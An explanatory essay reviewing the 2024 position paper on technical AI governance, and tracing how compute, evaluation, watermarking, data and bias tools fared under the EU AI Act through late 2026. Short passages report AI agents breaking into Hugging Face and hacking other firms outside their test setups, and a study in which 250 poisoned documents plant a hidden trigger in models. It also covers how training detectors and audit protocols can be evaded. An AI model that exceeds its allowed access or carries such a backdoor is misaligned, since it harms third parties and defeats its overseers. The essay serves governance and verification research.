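# "Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance": the 2024 position paper by Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and Undheim

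## What did the paper argue, and on what evidence?

AI governance is the mix of laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on technical work. A law that requires a company to test its model for dangerous abilities protects people only if a working test exists and someone at the regulator can tell a good test from a bad one. In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), Anka Reuel, Lisa Soder, Ben Bucknall and Trond Arne Undheim compared AI rules from the European Union, the United States and China with the machine-learning research of the time. They concluded that lawmakers were relying on tools that researchers had not yet built and on experts whom governments did not have.

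Reuel and Undheim worked at Stanford University, Soder at the London School of Economics, and Bucknall at two Oxford institutes, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Soder was also on the AI governance team at interface, a think tank, according to Soder's summary there, *Position Paper at ICML*. They presented the work in Vienna in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main research meetings.

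ICML had only just begun to take position papers in 2024, when it accepted 75 of them alongside more than 2,600 research papers (ICML, 2024). A position paper, as ICML defines it, argues for a view about what people should do, whereas a research paper reports completed work. In the *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023) asked for evidence and reasoning but told reviewers that they need not agree with the position. ICML also gave *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* one of its 144 oral slots. Its selection is good evidence that reviewers thought the argument worth hearing, but they could have accepted it without agreeing, so it is rather weak evidence that the argument is right.

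### The argument

Reuel and colleagues take two positions. One is that governments cannot properly carry out the AI rules they have already proposed without targeted machine-learning research, and that the need is urgent. The other is that technical researchers and policymakers have to work together more closely than they do. The authors do not set out their reasoning as a list of premises, but a fair reconstruction would be:

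1. AI rules set technical requirements, such as testing a model for risks or keeping personal data private.
2. Meeting those requirements, and enforcing them, takes technical tools and people with technical expertise.
3. Many of the tools are missing or unreliable, and there are too few of the experts.
4. Machine-learning researchers can supply both, by building the tools and by lending or moving their expertise to public bodies.
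5. So they should.

"Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance" argues that enforcing the technical requirements in AI rules takes expertise as well as tools. It points to three jobs that need this expertise: informing governments' priorities, turning policy goals into concrete requirements that someone can check, and enforcing those requirements. Its cautionary example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the crashes, and the software ended up in a low-risk category that spared it closer scrutiny. The paper acknowledges that limited resources and industry pressure also played a part.

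The paper's argument rests mostly on the claim that tools and experts are missing. Its survey of legal texts supports the claim about tools. As for experts, Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and Undheim concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments are.

The last step, from "can" to "should", assumes that the rules are worth carrying out, which the authors don't state. Someone who thinks the EU's AI law is a mistake could accept everything up to that point and conclude that the EU should repeal it. Someone else might doubt that the work is worth the sacrifice for the researcher, and the authors acknowledge lower public-sector pay and slower progress towards tenure. They also reject techno-solutionism, the habit of relying on technical fixes alone for problems that are also political or moral. They claim that technical work is necessary for governance, but not that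 it is sufficient.

### The five texts and the survey

The evidence comes from five documents, as they stood in the first half of 2024:

- The **EU AI Act**, which the Council of the EU approved in May 2024, is a binding law that covers all sectors and imposes heavier duties on riskier systems.
- The **Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights**, which the White House published in October 2022, is a non-binding statement of principles for automated systems.
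- **Executive Order 14110**, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave federal agencies a long list of AI tasks and required developers of the most capable models to report to the government.
- China's **provisions on algorithmic recommendation**, in force since March 2022, govern the algorithms that online services use to recommend, rank and filter information.
- China's **provisions on deep synthesis**, in force since January 2023, govern services that generate or alter text, sound, images and video, deepfakes included.

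(The ground has shifted since, most of all in the United States, where the next administration rescinded earlier safety requirements, as the Hoover Institution recounts.)

Reuel and colleagues sorted the requirements in these texts under four headings (data, compute, model and output) adapted from earlier work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford. Under each heading, they quoted a few clauses and asked whether these could be met with the research available at the time.

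Compute is the clearest example. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's most demanding class, and its provider must notify the European Commission. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, according to the slides for the ICML talk *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*.

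A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold and well under the American one. The developer can quickly calculate this, but an outsider usually can't, because only the company knows the inputs.

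The outsider lacks a means of verification, which is checking whether a specific claim about an AI system is true or whether someone has met a specific rule. Reuel and colleagues wrote that in 2024 no method existed to verify even that a large training run was under way. They mention chips that would cap or report their own computations, but only as a proposal. So even if companies obeyed the reporting rule, governments would mostly have to take their word for it. The talk slides also include a doubt about whether compute is a good stand-in for risk.

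The difficulty with models is evaluation, which means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, what risks it poses or what effects it has. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which found that no evaluations existed for many kinds of risk. Where tests did exist, it was uncertain whether they measured what they were meant to measure. The executive order also asked companies how they protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Reuel and colleagues cite recent leaks and note that no countermeasure is ready for use, including watermarking a model so that investigators can trace who leaked it.

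The data examples are more mixed. The EU AI Act calls for training data with suitable statistical properties and attention to bias, but researchers have no agreed definition of fairness to measure bias against. The American and Chinese texts call for protection of personal data, but attackers could extract it from language models with crafted prompts, and no robust defence was available. Under the Blueprint, people should have a say over how others use their data. They have very little say if they cannot find out whether a model was trained on it, which was often impossible without the developer's disclosure or inside access to the model.

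On model outputs, the paper discusses the executive order's interest in labelling and detecting AI-generated content. Watermarks had improved, but detecting content without a watermark remained hard in every medium. In a later talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) used watermarking as an example of policymakers promoting a solution that might not work. The Chinese rule that recommendation services uphold mainstream values is hard to satisfy for a different reason, because methods for training a model to follow chosen values did not work every time and users could get around them.

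The survey somewhat conflates two different kinds of gap. Better engineering could plausibly close the compute gap, but closing the fairness gap also requires people to decide which idea of fairness the law should adopt.

### How much the survey can bear

Reuel and colleagues call their survey a "systematic review". In medicine and the social sciences, that term means a review with a stated search procedure and stated criteria for including or excluding documents, so that another team could repeat it. The paper states no such procedure or criteria. Reuel and colleagues chose the three jurisdictions because they are influential in AI and because other countries may copy their rules. That is sensible, but it is a judgement, as is the choice of texts within each jurisdiction. They say in a footnote that they left out China's Interim Measures for generative AI services for lack of space. The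 omission is awkward because many of their examples concern generative AI, and they cite the same measures in their introduction as a sign of how fast governments are moving.

They were also selective within the texts, and at least once this weakened their own case. From the deep synthesis provisions they quote Article 7, a general duty to have systems for data security and similar matters. Articles 16 to 18, in the translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), are far more concrete. Providers must attach technical marks to generated content and put conspicuous labels on anything that might mislead the public, and nobody may use technical means to remove the labels. This binding duty depends directly on watermarking and similar tools. But when discussing output, the authors illustrate the labelling problem only with the American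 order. The passage they quote from it is about developing further standards and techniques, so the order's drafters evidently knew that the tools were unfinished.

Other examples are weaker than they look. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, so a provider can presumably comply by using the best tests available, however poor those are. The Chinese recommendation rules, in Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), require services to "take measures" against harmful information and to set up mechanisms for manual intervention. A company could partly comply by hiring editors. Rules like these don't seem to require the impossible. The more serious worry is that a company could comply in full and the public would still get much less protection than the wording suggests.

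This probably doesn't undermine the argument. A few well-chosen examples are enough to show that some important rules lack the tools they need, and the compute and evaluation examples are good ones. But the survey can't show how common the problem is. Reuel and colleagues write that "many" of the necessary techniques are underdeveloped or non-existent, but they never count the requirements they examined or say what share lacked adequate techniques. Readers also can't use the paper to decide which gap to work on first. One section heading refers to prioritising research, but the impact statement describes the directions as illustrative and unranked.

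### What happens when rules outrun tools

Reuel and colleagues expect badly designed or badly executed rules on AI registration, disclosure and approval before sale to do harm. Such rules might fail to make products safe while burdening researchers with paperwork. They might also favour large, established companies, which can absorb the cost of a vague or unworkable requirement more easily than a start-up or a university group can. Reuel and colleagues offer no measurements to support this prediction. They rely on earlier work, including a review of the literature on regulatory capture (industry bending regulation to its own interests), a newspaper opinion piece and an article by legal scholars and computer scientists at Stanford.

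That article is one of two earlier pieces that had already made much of the case. The first is Mauricio Baker's 2022 post, "AI governance needs technical work". Baker was writing for technically trained people who thought they had to choose between AI safety research and non-technical policy work, and pointed out a third option, technical work to make governance succeed. Baker's examples included chips that track how many computations they perform, security for model weights, forecasting and technical standards. One expert estimated that only about 8 to 15 full-time workers were then doing such work with a focus on large-scale risks. The position paper repeats the hardware idea almost unchanged. But Baker was mostly discussing possible future regulations and agreements, while two years later Reuel and colleagues could quote articles and thresholds from existing rules.

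The Stanford article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, circulated in 2023, and the final version appeared in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024. Guha and colleagues examine four popular proposals for the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They ask whether the technology exists to carry out each one and whether any institution could run it. They identify three technical obstacles: the tool may not exist, experts may disagree about what a goal such as fairness means, or the available methods may force a trade-off, as when protecting people's privacy makes discrimination harder to detect. They also say that no US agency was well placed or resourced to audit AI systems. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on the same work, adds that licensing could impede useful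 safety research and concentrate the market in a few rich companies.

Both parts of the diagnosis, missing tools and missing capacity, were in print before the position paper. Reuel and colleagues added a comparison across three jurisdictions and an appeal to machine-learning researchers. Their recommendations also differ from those of Guha and colleagues, who advise policymakers to hold back from heavy regulation until they have thought through what is feasible, and to begin with modest steps such as reporting of harmful incidents and oversight of third-party auditors (organisations independent of both developer and regulator that test AI systems or check compliance). Reuel and colleagues largely take the rules as given and ask researchers to catch up with them. A government could do some of both, but a regulator that must start enforcing rules next year can't wait for a research programme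 that may take five years.

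## Do the tools that the laws assumed exist now?

Some of these tools now exist in rough form. Researchers have built a prototype that recognises AI training without inspecting the model, a tool that Reuel and colleagues said did not exist. Watermarks are in wider use. Evaluation is still unreliable, and nobody has settled what makes a model fair.

There are three kinds of gap. In some cases no tool exists, and in others a tool exists but is too unreliable to enforce a law with. In the third kind, the goal is undefined, so nobody could say whether a tool had met it.

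| Gap | Position in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a large training run | No tool | Unreliable: a prototype that needs tamper-proof chips |
| Evaluating models for risk | No tool for many risks, unreliable for others | Unreliable, though the EU can now demand access to models |
| Protecting model weights | No tool ready for use | The EU asks companies to describe their security |
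| Marking and detecting AI-generated content | Unreliable | Unreliable, but marking is now a legal duty in the EU and China |
| Tracing training data | Mostly no tool without inside access | Companies must publish summaries, and many are thin or missing |
| Keeping personal data private | Unreliable | A stronger method exists, at a high cost in performance |
| Measuring bias | Undefined goal | Undefined goal |

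### What became of the five texts

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. A table of compute rules in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order's 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold as revoked. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights never had legal force, so there was nothing to repeal, and the new administration did not adopt it.

In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. The measures, which took effect that September, spell out the labelling duties in the deep synthesis provisions.

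The EU AI Act has changed the most. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for those models. It can demand information, demand access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep these powers in reserve.

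The Office soon used them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

### Compute: what could a regulator see?

Take the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is roughly 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip. Then:

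- 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second for the whole cluster
- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

So the company crosses the threshold in about a month. With 100,000 chips it would take about three days.

During that month, a regulator could see a large building and, with access to the right records, the chip purchases and electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 7 megawatts. But a company might use the same chips in the same building for weather simulation or for inference (running a finished model to answer people's requests). A regulator couldn't reliably distinguish these uses from training by looking at an electricity bill. In practice, the Act relies on the company to notify the Commission.

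Reuel and colleagues found no way to check on the company. Two years later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presented a classifier that does part of that checking. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes an international agreement to restrict AI training and so has a stake in such methods working. But the two researchers spent much of their effort trying to fool their own classifier, and they invited others to try.

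Every second, the classifier takes nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. It has no access to the model, the training data or the code. A random forest of 400 decision trees, which vote on the answer, then labels each 30-second stretch as training or something else. Rahman and Tajdari trained and tested it on about 1,400 runs across nine models of chip. These included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, as well as 421 runs in which they disguised the training.

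It works because training uses a lot of computation, which is hard to hide. By the usual rule of thumb, it takes six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it. Inference needs only the forward part, so training takes about three times as much computation for the same number of tokens. A developer can spread the extra energy use over time, or train less, but can't avoid it.

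The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training under way would have about 306 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. Because large training runs last for weeks, a regulator could wait for a signal to persist for days before acting. This would help if the false alarms came at random, but it wouldn't help much with a program that happens to resemble training, because its signal would persist too. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can also adjust the threshold for an alarm, with a higher threshold giving fewer false alarms but missing more training runs.

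The classifier was worse at detecting disguised training when the disguise was new to it. In the hardest test, the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version, and the updated classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the unfamiliar disguises. It did far better on machines with several chips working together, the more relevant case for large models, where it detected at least 99.6%. But the biggest machines tested had eight chips, less than a thousandth of the number in the example above.

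I think a regulator would run into two further limits on the first day. First, a company that controls its own chips could falsify the readings, so the method needs tamper-resistant readings, signed transmission and protected monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari leave the hardware for this as the next problem to solve. Second, the classifier recognises training but does not count FLOP. To apply the 10^25 threshold, someone would still have to work out which chips belonged to the same run and add up the FLOP each had performed.

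So the 2024 claim is out of date as Reuel and colleagues worded it, though the EU could not enforce its threshold with this tool today. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers also explains that spreading training over many sites weakens compute thresholds in general. None of the threshold rules that Ansari examined attaches any duty to inference, even though a model can become more capable when its user uses more computation on each answer.

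### Models: access has improved more than testing

Since 2024 the law on evaluation has moved faster than the science. Article 55 leaves testing to companies, but the AI Office can now insist on testing a model itself. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers the technical means by which companies must grant access and the selection of independent experts (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). This power removes one obstacle, because outsiders often could not examine a model closely without the developer's permission.

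It doesn't tell the experts which test to run. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, are a good example. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract on evaluating the safety and security of agents, which suggests that it may not yet have a dependable test. Part of the difficulty, according to Ansari, is that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, which a company or user can change after the test.

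Recent incidents show why such tests are needed. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside the test environment (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, and lawyers were disputing how far the Act reached (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These incidents don't prove that an evaluation failed, because the companies may have known that their models were capable of this and misjudged how well they had contained them.

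The evidence on the security of model weights is thinner. The executive order would have made American companies report how they protected their weights, but that requirement no longer exists. In its August requests, the European Commission asked companies how they prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model. It also asked about outside evaluators' access and how companies monitor a model's use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine. But a written answer is weak evidence that a company's security would stop a capable thief, and the Office would have to inspect or test the defences to find out.

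### Output: marking works when the maker cooperates

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated or altered content and labels on deepfakes. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to do this, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Politis reported in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the labelling rules.

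OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses two methods together. C2PA attaches a signed record of a file's origin, and SynthID hides a watermark in the content. The watermark can survive a screenshot that loses the record. OpenAI has extended the system to audio but says text will have to wait until standards mature, 高 reports. The Act's marking duty is in force and already covers text, so by its own account OpenAI can't yet fully meet it with the tools it has chosen.

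China's 2025 measures are less demanding about watermarks, which they encourage but don't require. They do require visible labels on content that might mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Any provider can write metadata, so the metadata rule is easy to follow, but metadata is also easily lost when someone copies or converts a file.

Neither approach does much about people who don't want to cooperate. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave the marks out, and an investigator then has to recognise AI-generated content without them, which is harder. The new rules will probably make ordinary AI content easier to identify but do less about deliberate deception, which presumably worries the public most.

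### Data: one gap that research can't close

The EU has worked around the lack of a tool for tracing training data by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In principle, nobody then has to work it out from the model. Many companies have published only thin summaries or none, according to Euractiv, and the Commission has asked more than 30 of them to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Even with a good summary, a particular person can't find out whether a company used their photographs or medical records. The regulator also still needs a way to check that a summary is true.

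Differential privacy is a well-understood method of protecting privacy that adds noise during training so that no single piece of data has much influence on the model. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a small language model released in September 2025, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Companies can therefore have strong protection if they give up a lot of performance. Better research could plausibly reduce that loss.

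Bias is different. The AI Act's requirement to attend to it applies to high-risk systems. Software that sorts job applications is one of them, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Suppose such a program screens 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are. It treats the groups alike in one sense: in both, it picks the same share *t* of the qualified applicants and the same share *f* of the unqualified ones. The numbers it picks are:

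- Group A: 60*t* + 40*f*
- Group B: 30*t* + 70*f*

These are equal only if *t* = *f*, meaning the program is as likely to pick an unqualified applicant as a qualified one. So any useful program can't give the two groups both equal error rates and equal numbers of offers, though many people would call either kind of equality "fair".

Better engineering can't remove the conflict between these two kinds of fairness, because it is mathematical. Researchers can measure how much increasing one kind reduces the other in a given program. They can also ask whether the label "qualified" reflects past discrimination. But someone with the authority has to decide which kind the law protects, and they might reasonably decide differently for hiring than for medical screening.

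Checking a program for racial bias usually requires knowing applicants' race, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This makes bias easier to measure but doesn't settle the choice between definitions.

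### The standards were late, so the EU moved the deadline

The AI Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, technical documents written by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has checked that standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

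The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline slipped to August 2026, the month the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft that does well enough in consultation can skip the final vote, with any comments left for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". One standard, on how companies manage quality, is now in place. The standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, and it took effect for the Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

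By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would depend on whether the standards were ready (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates in the final Digital Omnibus (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission). The postponement does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

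This is probably the best real-world evidence for the position paper's warning. A government passed technical rules before the means of complying with them were ready, and the public has to wait at least 16 months longer for protection. But the delay only partly supports the case for more machine-learning research. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, its causes were the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the need for agreement in a very large and varied committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. New research might help with the last of these, but the others require more staff, more time and people willing to compromise.

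### Could a rule come first and force the invention?

One could object that the rule should come first, because companies have little reason to build a tool if governments wait for it before writing the rule. Lawyers call rules that deliberately require more than current technology can deliver "technology-forcing", and such rules have worked before.

The best-known case is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and carmakers protested that they couldn't do it in time. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave them an extra year but set interim limits, and most 1975 cars came with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car. The law did less well with nitrogen oxides. Congress had also required a 90% cut in those, but relaxed it in 1977, and the original standard didn't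 take effect nationwide until the 1990s.

It helped that Congress had set a numerical target, catalysts were already a promising technology, the companies were few and rich, and the penalties were large. Most importantly, the regulator could measure what came out of the exhaust pipe, so it could tell whether a carmaker had built a clean car without knowing how to build one itself.

Watermarking fits this pattern fairly well. A regulator could set a target, such as the share of marks that must survive ordinary copying and compression, and test products against it. The EU's deadline may already be having some effect, although it isn't certain that the law caused OpenAI's move into audio.

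Training detection and risk evaluation fit the comparison much less well, because the missing tool is the measuring instrument itself. It is as if Congress had set the 90% target before anyone could test exhaust fumes. Companies also have little reason to invent an instrument used mainly to catch them breaking the rules, so governments and independent researchers would probably have to pay for it. A law could still force part of the work, for instance by requiring chipmakers to build in readings that the chip's owner can't falsify.

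For bias, a deadline isn't enough, because companies also need to know what target to meet. Carmakers in 1970 knew what a 90% cut in emissions meant. Companies that sell hiring software will have a fixed deadline in December 2027, but unless the standards or the courts choose a definition of fairness by then, they will have to guess which one the law requires.

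## What did the Open Problems report add?

The position paper used examples to show that laws relied on missing tools, but it didn't give researchers a full list of what to work on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) provided a list about a month later. Reuel and Bucknall led a team of more than thirty people who divided the field into a grid of topics and wrote 101 example research questions. The team included Soder, as well as Mauricio Baker and Neel Guha, who had made much of the position paper's case in earlier work. A revised version of the report came out in April 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Reuel and Bucknall note on the first page that the other authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

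### A definition with three uses

Reuel and Bucknall define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". In a talk also called *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, given just before the release, Bucknall (2024) said there were several definitions to choose from. The one they chose is broad enough to cover both an engineer who designs a tamper-proof chip and an analyst who only estimates how many such chips a country has.

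The report gives three uses for this work:

- **Identifying where governments need to act.** An analyst who tracks the falling cost of training might find that small groups will soon be able to build models that only large companies can build today.
- **Informing the choice between policies.** Before a government adopts a threshold, someone can estimate how many companies it would cover and how easily they could dodge it.
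- **Enhancing the options.** Engineers can build tools that make a rule easier to enforce or to obey, such as chips that report their own computations.

The position paper was mostly about the last of these, because it started from rules that governments had already written. The other two matter before a rule exists, so they should interest even someone who thinks the EU's AI law was a mistake. In a 2025 talk, Bucknall said that a decision not to regulate should also be informed.

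Bucknall illustrated the lack of information with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 89% for what the models can do, 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the models' impact. Bucknall suggested that developers may disclose little about impact because they have no good way of measuring it, not necessarily because they are hiding it. If so, the public wouldn't learn much from a law that only requires disclosure.

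### The grid

The position paper sorted legal requirements by the part of AI they concern. The Open Problems report keeps a similar set of four "targets" (data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment) and adds "capacities", the things a government or auditor needs to be able to do for each target. These include evaluating it (assessment), seeing or using it without exposing private or confidential material (access), checking claims about it (verification), and protecting it from theft, misuse or tampering (security).

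Crossing these four capacities with the four targets gives sixteen boxes. Here is one problem from each:

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding harmful material in huge datasets | Telling what kind of work a chip is doing | Testing models reliably | Measuring effects on society |
| **Access** | Letting outsiders study a dataset privately | Giving academics enough computing power | Letting auditors examine a model | Letting researchers study records of use |
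| **Verification** | Proving what a model was trained on | Confirming where a chip is | Confirming a model's claimed properties | Confirming that content is AI-generated |
| **Security** | Preventing extraction of training data | Making hardware tamper-proof | Preventing theft of a model | Detecting attacks on a system in use |

The remaining two capacities, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, apply to all four targets. Operationalisation means turning policy goals into checkable requirements. Bucknall's example is a compute threshold. Technical experts propose which computations to count, and each way of counting covers a different set of models. Policymakers may then reply that they wanted to cover only a handful of models, and the experts have to revise their proposal.

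Ecosystem monitoring means tracking trends in AI's development, use and effects. It has already proved crucial to policymakers, according to a summary of the report, interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. The same summary describes hardware mechanisms as largely unproven for governance. A government that wants results soon might therefore do better to fund good data on the industry than new chips, though collecting data doesn't enforce anything.

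### Proving what a model was trained on

Suppose a hospital refuses to let an AI company use its patient records, and the company says it never used them. An auditor could assess the company's dataset by searching it for the records. But the company might have trained its model on a different dataset from the one it showed the auditor. Verification requires the company to show that the model was trained on a particular dataset and nothing else, in a way the auditor can confirm without trusting the company.

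In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a protocol for doing so, called proof of training data. In outline:

1. The developer records the run: the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved along the way, known as checkpoints.
2. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that the training will use, so that it can't choose convenient ones later.
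3. The checker picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the record.
4. The checker also looks for signs of fresh memory. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen, so each checkpoint should do well on the data that supposedly came right before it.

Reuel and Bucknall find three weaknesses in the protocol. The first is that it can miss small harmful additions. Suppose the checker repeats 50 of a run's 1,000 stretches, chosen at random. If the developer falsified ten stretches, the checker has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one. If the developer put all the forbidden data into a single stretch, the chance is 5%. Repeating even 5% of the 10^25 FLOP run described earlier would occupy 10,000 chips for about a day and a half. The memory test doesn't help much either, because the developer did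 train on the declared data, along with the forbidden data.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that adding just 250 malicious documents to the training data was enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The protocol also doesn't suit training runs whose data isn't known in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and learns from its scores, so much of the data is generated during the run. Companies rely on this method far more now than in 2023, which makes the weakness more serious.

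Finally, the checker sees confidential material, including the training data and the model itself. Few companies would hand these to a rival government's inspectors. And if the data includes medical records that the company used lawfully, the check creates a new privacy problem.

Researchers have since made some progress on confidentiality. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs an audit inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. This lets the developer and the auditor keep the model and the test questions secret from each other. They tested it on Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta. But the prototype only audits finished models, and extending it to cover weeks of training on thousands of chips would be a much bigger job.

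Two proposals from MIRI's 2026 workshop papers could help with small additions. In one, a device taps every wire into and out of a data centre, computes a short fingerprint of the data passing through, and stores it elsewhere. Auditors never see the data, but they can ask the owner to send it again and check that the fingerprints match. In principle, undeclared data would leave a trace on its way in, but data that a model generates inside the data centre would not. A record that some data entered also doesn't prove that anyone trained on it.

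The other paper, by Naci Cankaya, won the workshop's prize for best paper. Chips don't always give the same answer to the same calculation, so an auditor who repeats a computation normally has to accept an approximate match, which leaves room to hide cheating. Cankaya found that most of this apparent randomness comes from how a developer arranges its hardware and software. As MIRI explains, an auditor who knows the arrangement can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya showed this for inference. If it also worked for training, an auditor could repeat part of a training run and treat any mismatch as a sign of cheating.

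None of this is a working proof of training data for a large modern model. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about a model's training without unrestricted access to its weights.

### Where the field stops

Reuel and Bucknall leave out work that directly makes a model safer, unless it also supports governance. This excludes training a model to refuse to help with a bioweapon but includes a test that a regulator can use to check whether the model reliably refuses.

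Software that detects attempts to trick a model is harder to classify. A company that uses it only to block those attempts is making its own product safer. If the company also tells a regulator about the attempts, the regulator can learn how often people attack the system, and perhaps whether the company's defences are adequate. The report counts detecting attacks as part of security. The boundary seems to depend on how people use a tool, which its inventor may not know.

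People in the field have not kept strictly to this boundary. *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, by Soder and Wei, repeats the 2024 definition almost word for word, but its examples are evaluations, access controls and "safeguards". Many safeguards make a model safer directly. A loose boundary is harmless at a conference, but it makes it hard to count the people working on technical AI governance or the funding it receives.

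### How the team made the list, and what it recommends

The team searched the literature, held focus groups and revised the taxonomy with the help of experts. Reuel and Bucknall call the catalogue incomplete, although Bucknall described it as "fairly comprehensive" in a 2025 talk. The method is a sensible way to collect problems that specialists already recognise, but it is less likely to find problems they have all overlooked or to show that a popular problem doesn't matter much.

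The 101 research questions also can't show how many legal requirements lack adequate tools, because the team didn't derive the questions by going through the laws clause by clause. The position paper had left that number open too. The count of 101 is itself partly arbitrary, since one large question can be split into three smaller ones.

The position paper addressed its appeals mainly to researchers, while the recommendations in interface's summary are mostly for governments and funders. They should pay for the research through open calls, drawing on experts in neighbouring fields. Policymakers should work with technical experts to set feasible goals. International summits, the G7 and the UN's advisory body on AI should give the subject more attention.

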